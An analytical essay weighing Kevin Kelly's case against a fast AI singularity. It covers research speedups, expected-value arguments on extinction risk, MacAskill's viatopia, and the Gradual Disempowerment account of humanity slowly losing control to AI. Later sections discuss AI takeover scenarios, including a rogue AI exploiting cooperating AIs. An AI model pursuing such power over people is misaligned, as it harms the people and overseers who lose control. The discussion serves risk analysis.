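All this supports Kelly's view that intelligence has many dimensions better than his squirrel example does, but it does not support the idea that progress along them is slow. Kelly himself now projects an exponential trend. In his October essay, he estimates that the cost of a given AI capability halves every six or seven months, and he expects individuals to be able to train a model like today's best within about a decade. His estimate concerns price rather than the most capable AI, but it implies much faster improvement than 1% a year.

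### Thinkism

Kelly's fifth and most original claim is that progress is held back by more than a lack of intelligence. He calls the opposite belief "thinkism". An AI that read every paper in biology still couldn't work out how a cell ages, he argues, because the answer depends on experiments that nobody has done, and living cells can't be hurried. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulation helps, but it runs faster than the real process only by leaving something out, and someone has to check it against that process in real time. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up discovery significantly, but not that it can make discovery instant.

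Mathematics is the clearest exception. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the result with computer checks, described in his *Alpöge/Claude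 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof required no experiments. For 167 years, mathematicians had lacked only the right reasoning, so thinkism was true in this case. Kelly's examples all come from the experimental sciences, and the proof doesn't contradict them, but it shows that his general statement that problems "need far more than just intelligence" is too broad. The proof also counts against his Swiss-army knife analogy, because Claude is one of the generalists he describes.

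In biology his argument is much stronger. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four spent on analysis and planning and six on waiting for results from cells, animals and patients. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years, so development would be only 1.7 times as fast. More generally, if a fraction *w* of the time is spent waiting, faster thinking alone can multiply the speed by at most 1/*w*. But a better scientist can shorten the wait by choosing more informative experiments, so that fewer are needed, and by running many of them side by side. Kaura expects good inference to get further from limited data than people predict, and points out that people will want a useful AI to have data and instruments, so it won't be left to think in isolation.

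AI research matters most here, because a singularity depends on AI that improves AI. Kelly argues that inventing new kinds of minds also takes experiments, data, and trial and error, so an AI can't make itself smarter just by thinking hard. He is right about the experiments, but they run on computers, and AI agents can write the code, start the runs and read the results. Unlike experiments in biology, they don't have to wait for cells to metabolize.

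Recent estimates partly show how much of this work agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that, of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Performance varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, contrasts the 79% success rate on those checks with a 75% failure rate on inference code, which runs a model once it is trained.

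People still play a large part in the work. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI wrote that its staff set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. It also expected overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. One is computing power, since a large training run can take months and a great deal of money, no matter how skilled its designer is.

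The net effect on the pace of research is harder to establish. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. None of this amounts to an AI that improves itself without help. But Kelly ruled out such an AI on the grounds that thinking can't replace experiments, and that argument fails if the AI can run experiments too.

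### Gradual overtaking

Kelly ended his 2017 essay by admitting that he could be wrong. He thought a singularity was highly unlikely but not impossible, and likened the risk to that of an asteroid strike. He also agreed that people should build friendly AIs with values that match ours.

The most plausible part of Kelly's case is that AI won't surpass us at a single moment. Felten agrees. He thinks machine intelligence will almost certainly surpass ours eventually, quite possibly within our lifetimes, but if intelligence stays multi-dimensional, he expects this to happen gradually, in more and more dimensions. A reader of Kaura's post gave a good reason to expect the same: if a capable mind is a complicated bundle of specialised parts, then progress comes part by part, different jobs suit different designs, and it is hard for one AI to redesign itself alone. But the reader granted that a slowly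 growing world of such AIs would still overtake humans.

Kelly's preference for many kinds of AI also does not rule out superhuman ability. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes a global supermind made of millions of dumb ones. In October he again preferred many AIs to a few, because having many would spread power.

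Whether it would also be safer is unclear. Another reader of Kaura's post argued that cooperative AIs would outcompete a rogue one and restrain it. Kaura answered that they might cooperate only until one found a way to exploit the rest, and that if developers had given them all the same flaw, having many AIs wouldn't correct for it. The reader asked for a proof of the first point, which Kaura didn't provide.

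Kelly and Felten also mean different things by "gradual." Felten means only that machines will not surpass humans on a single day, which could be true even if the whole process took five years. Kelly's argument requires the process to take decades, because learning by use is slow.

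## The objection from catastrophe, and other criticisms

In his 2026 essay, Kelly concedes that protopia "only works if the compounding is not interrupted". His examples of an interruption are an asteroid strike and a nuclear world war, and he writes as if people would recover from either. He thinks a catastrophe could set civilization back "ages", but that increasing returns can eventually make up for even the most horrible disasters.

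That is true of partial losses. At 1% growth a year, people who lost half of everything would regain it in about 70 years, and people who lost nine-tenths would need about 230. But growth can't make up for a total loss, because nothing is left to grow. Those who fear AI doom are worried about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, permanent collapse, or permanent loss of control.

### Weighing 1% a year against extinction

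A hypothetical example, which is not Kelly's, shows how much this matters. Suppose the world improves by 1% a year for ten years. It ends the decade with 1.01^10, or about 1.105, times as much good as it started with. Now suppose that the technology behind the improvement also has a 10% chance of destroying everything during that decade. The expected value is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

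0.9 × 1.105 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.994

On average, the world is slightly worse off than if it had stood still, although nine times out of ten, people would see only steady progress. The result depends on the rate of improvement, and Kelly has used several different rates.

| Yearly gain | Value after ten safe years | Expected value with a 10% chance of losing everything | Chance of losing everything that would cancel the gain |
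|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.010 | 0.909 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.105 | 0.994 | 9.5% |
| 2% | 1.219 | 1.097 | 18.0% |

At 2% a year the gamble pays, at least by the end of the decade. But a catastrophe would also destroy every later year, so the long run matters more. If the danger passed after ten years and growth continued, the gamble would eventually beat standing still forever. The more realistic alternative is a delay. Suppose people could remove a risk *p* by giving up *n* years of growth at a yearly rate *g*. In the long run, the delay and the gamble have equal expected value when

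(1 + *g*)^(−*n*) = 1 − *p*

With growth of 1% a year, removing a 10% risk is worth a delay of about 10.6 years, removing a 1% risk about one year, and removing a 0.1% risk about five weeks. A tail risk, an outcome judged unlikely but extremely bad, can thus dominate a decision.

The formula also creates a problem for Kelly, because slower growth means less is lost by delay. Someone who expected AI to make the world 10% better every year would accept a delay of only about 1.1 years to remove a 10% risk. Kelly expects much smaller gains, so the formula implies that he should accept a longer delay. He could answer that a delay might not remove the risk, especially if some developers ignored it, and that people who died while waiting for a cure would not share in the later gains.

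One source for a figure like 10% is Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, but reports of his estimate differ. Gilman reports it as above 10% this decade, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) also gives "more than 10%". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, gives the period as ten years and adds that Hubinger considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards. If "this decade" ends in 2030, Gilman's period is less than half as long as Maxwell's. And if the estimate assumes no proper safeguards, the risk with them would be lower.

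Gilman also doubts the number and agrees with Denise Hearn, who remarked more crudely that Hubinger seemed to have plucked it from nowhere. Hubinger's job makes his opinion worth hearing, but Pinker's complaint about extinction odds applies to his figure too. Still, the argument for caution doesn't depend on the exact number. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, removing the risk would be worth about a year of Kelly's progress.

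### What survivors can learn

Kelly's confidence comes from history, which only survivors can write. Imagine 200 civilizations that all invent the same powerful technology. In 100 of them it is harmless, and in the other 100 it has a 10% chance of causing extinction. About 190 civilizations survive, and historians in every one of them find that their ancestors always solved their problems in time. None of them can tell from this record which group their civilization was in.

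The record has some value, since smaller disasters and near misses leave evidence. If a technology had repeatedly killed thousands of people, that history would be some warning that it could kill more. But good outcomes from ships, farming and electricity are weak evidence about whether a new technology could cause a disaster with no survivors.

Kelly's method of steering a technology, which is to watch what it does and then remedy the harm, has the same limitation. Farmers could stop spraying DDT on crops because people survived the first mistakes and noticed them. The method would fail if the first serious mistake with superintelligence left nobody able to correct it.

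The mathematician John von Neumann recommended something like Kelly's approach in a 1955 essay on whether humanity could survive technology. He thought most first guesses about the effects of new technology were wrong, and that safety depended on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes him at length and agrees that people have done surprisingly well at solving the problems technology creates. But Nielsen is less sure that people will keep up if superintelligence creates problems faster.

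Nielsen worries most about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. He thinks people will probably discover one if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would make that happen sooner. An AI that obeyed its user perfectly would not solve this problem, because the user might belong to a doomsday cult. The risk also complicates Kelly's preference for many AIs under many people's control. Spreading AI widely makes it harder for one company or one machine to take over, but it could also give more people the means to cause a disaster.

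Kelly wants more than precautionary evidence before governments act, and Nielsen gives three reasons why anything stronger is hard to supply for superintelligence. A path to extinction that people can already describe in detail doesn't take a superhuman mind to find. A convincing enough warning would lead people to prevent the disaster it describes. And anyone who knows of a workable way to cause extinction has good reason not to publish it. These obstacles are real, but they would exist even if the danger were imaginary, so the lack of a detailed scenario isn't strong evidence for either side.

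### Is AI like an asteroid?

Kelly replied to the argument from catastrophe in a 2017 essay for The Technium, where he compared the threat from superhuman AI to that of an asteroid strike. He thought the AI threat was worth considering but too unlikely to guide science and policy. In the same way, he argued, people should support the B612 Foundation, a nonprofit that works to protect Earth from asteroids, but shouldn't let the possibility of a strike govern climate policy, space travel or city planning.

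This is a sensible way to treat a remote danger, but other people estimate that AI is far more dangerous than asteroids. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at about 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and comets and about 1 in 10 for AI that doesn't act as people intend, which is 100,000 times as high.

Ord made these judgments before any of today's leading models existed. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that readers should not take them as precise or completely objective, since he meant only to show the right order of magnitude. The AI estimate also has no historical record behind it, whereas astronomers can count craters and track large asteroids. Even so, if Ord had overstated the risk from AI a thousandfold, it would still be 100 times the risk from asteroids.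 Kelly would have to reject the AI estimate almost entirely, and his main ground for doing so is his argument against superhuman AI, which later progress has weakened.

The analogy is also weak because city planners can reasonably ignore an asteroid whose path they can't affect, whereas AI companies create the danger by building more powerful systems, and their decisions can raise or lower it. A closer comparison would be a mining company that wanted to steer asteroids toward Earth, whose regulators would be expected to consider the chance of an impact.

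Kelly's 2026 essay supports more action than his 2017 comparison suggests. He writes that people need institutions and planetary cooperation to make sure disasters never happen, and lists asteroid tracking, nuclear monitoring and climate relief. The list omits AI, but the same reasoning applies to it. His test of growing options also applies, since extinction would permanently remove all options.

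### MacAskill and viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026) that protopia would be an inadequate guide to the arrival of superintelligence. He treats Kelly's protopianism and Karl Popper's piecemeal engineering as one idea, that people should solve the most urgent near-term problems one by one, without acting on any larger view of where society should go. He sees much to recommend this, but he expects many huge problems to arrive at once, and people will then need a way to choose between them. For example, they might accelerate AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down to gain wisdom, security and the ability to cooperate. He thinks protopianism either can't settle that choice or favours short-term gains to the detriment of the long term.

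Kelly's rule of ranking known harms ahead of hypothetical ones does set priorities, but it leads to the result MacAskill fears. Because cancer is a known harm, the rule would favour accelerating AI to cure it, even if the hypothetical harm from AI were much worse.

In a note to the newsletter version of Forethought's essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill compares protopianism to hill-climbing, a type of algorithm that always takes a small step that improves on its present position. It will reach the top of some hill, but it can't reach a much higher one nearby if it would have to go down first. A pause in AI development might be such a downward step, because it would give up some benefits now for a better position later. The comparison is weak because nobody knows where the highest hill is. Popper and Kelly distrust blueprints because people who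 were sure they knew have often been wrong.

MacAskill shares that distrust, so he proposes aiming for a halfway stage rather than a destination. From this stage, which he calls viatopia, society would be well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody can yet describe it. He compares this to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. A society could likewise seek things that would help it reach almost any good future, such as scientific knowledge, material abundance, ways to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also need time and freedom to reflect on its values, and enough stability to protect these conditions.

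He defines a viatopia precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a well-informed observer would judge it today. If that outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a society with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of extinction has an expected value of 60 and qualifies, while a society certain of an outcome worth 40 doesn't. The definition alone therefore allows a high risk of extinction, which is why the separate goal of very low catastrophic risk matters.

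MacAskill's description of protopianism fits Popper better than Kelly. Kelly wants people to have long-range visions, and he tries to supply one in his "Desirable 100-year Future". In the 2026 essay he calls reaching protopia "primarily a labor of imagination" and says people steer by taking the long view. But people can't work out from a picture of an appealing world in 2126 whether to speed up or slow down AI now, so MacAskill's question about priorities remains open.

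Viatopia has its own practical difficulty. One reader of the newsletter objected that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss the future in this way, and that even the more enlightened can't agree, so expecting a consensus is itself utopian. In a forum reply, Charbel Raphael suggested combining protopia and viatopia. A "protopia budget" would pay for solving the most pressing problems one by one, while viatopia would provide a shared sense of direction. He admitted the shared direction would be the hard part, because common values usually come from history rather than design.

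Stephen Cave, the academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies the future of intelligence, goes further and explicitly defends utopianism. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia. His "pragmatic utopianism" draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century and tries to combine hope with humility. That humility partly answers Kelly's complaint that a utopia locks everyone into one set of values, and Kelly's own 100-year scenarios also describe a society worth wanting. They differ more over when to choose. Cave thinks people must decide which changes they want from artificial general intelligence, whereas Kelly expects them to learn most of what matters by living with it.

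### Raven's criticisms

In *kelly's antiheroes*, published on Velcro City, the writer Paul Graham Raven replies to Kelly's essay "The Case for Optimism" with criticisms that would hold even if AI posed no threat to anyone's survival. He calls optimism passive because it assumes that everything will work out if people carry on much as they are. He adds that stories about successful optimists suffer from survivorship bias, since histories mostly omit the optimists who failed.

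The charge of passivity is only partly fair. Kelly asks people to monitor technology, invent remedies and build institutions against disaster. But he also predicts that these efforts will succeed, and that prediction could make people less careful. Expecting trouble can be a good reason to prepare for it. Raven points out that optimism about the next harvest was not why early farming states built grain stores.

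Raven's second objection is that progress produces the problems Kelly expects it to solve. Kelly agrees that every solution creates new problems, but Raven doubts that people on a finite planet can always invent solutions to the problems caused by earlier inventions. He also asks what kind of ancestor would knowingly leave larger problems to the next generation. Kelly answers that the next generation will also be better able to solve them. That has been true for a few centuries, but the same historical evidence can't rule out a final failure.

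Raven is most persuasive about averages. Kelly concedes in "The Case for Optimism" that he is describing the world as a whole, that local harms are normal, and that some regions may suffer while the average improves. He says history suggests that bleak times are temporary, and Raven asks for whom. If 99 of 100 equally well-off people become 2% better off and the other loses everything, the average still rises by 0.98%, almost exactly Kelly's yearly gain, but the person who lost everything has no reason to call it progress. The objection doesn't refute Kelly's claim about the average, but it does mean that a rising average isn't enough to justify a technology to the people it harms.

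### Losing control one step at a time

Kelly's main argument against sudden catastrophe is that AI will change society slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control even if that change is slow. The paper is not about Kelly, but its argument is a problem for him because it does not depend on a sudden jump in ability or on AIs conspiring to take power.

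They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. People earn money by doing useful work, and companies compete for that money by making what people want. Governments also depend on citizens for taxes, work and military service, which gives even autocrats some reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

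AI could weaken a government's dependence on its citizens through a series of attractive changes. A company replaces some workers with AI and can sell its products more cheaply. Its competitors have to follow or lose business. The government taxes the profits and pays displaced workers an income, so they have more free time and may even be richer. But the government now gets its revenue from AI companies and has less need to listen to citizens. Those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

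Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the first, people stay comfortable but have less and less say in what the economy produces and what governments do. In the second, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could look like success for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Someone who judged AI by its effect on wages would see good results until late in the process.

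This is a direct problem for learning by use. Kelly relies on users to choose between technologies, governments to regulate them and inventors to fix the harm. All of these depend on people keeping their economic and political influence, which the process erodes. Kulveit and colleagues also say that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough, because every system could do its job while society drifted away from what people want. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

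The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* is not inevitable. Governments already support many people who do no paid work, and voters could insist on a share of the wealth from AI while they still had the power to do so. The paper makes a stronger case that incentives would change than that people would fail to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like this one for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose power. A war, an economic crisis or a political backlash might break that pattern. But Kelly can't easily use this objection, because protopia also assumes uninterrupted progress.

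Kelly's test of growing options might not reveal the danger either. People in a comfortable, AI-run economy could have more films, foods, hobbies and places to live every year, and by Kelly's count each year would be better than the last, even if they were losing the ability to change how the economy works or who controls it. MacAskill also wants to preserve options, but he means the range of futures still open to society, which can shrink while personal choices increase.
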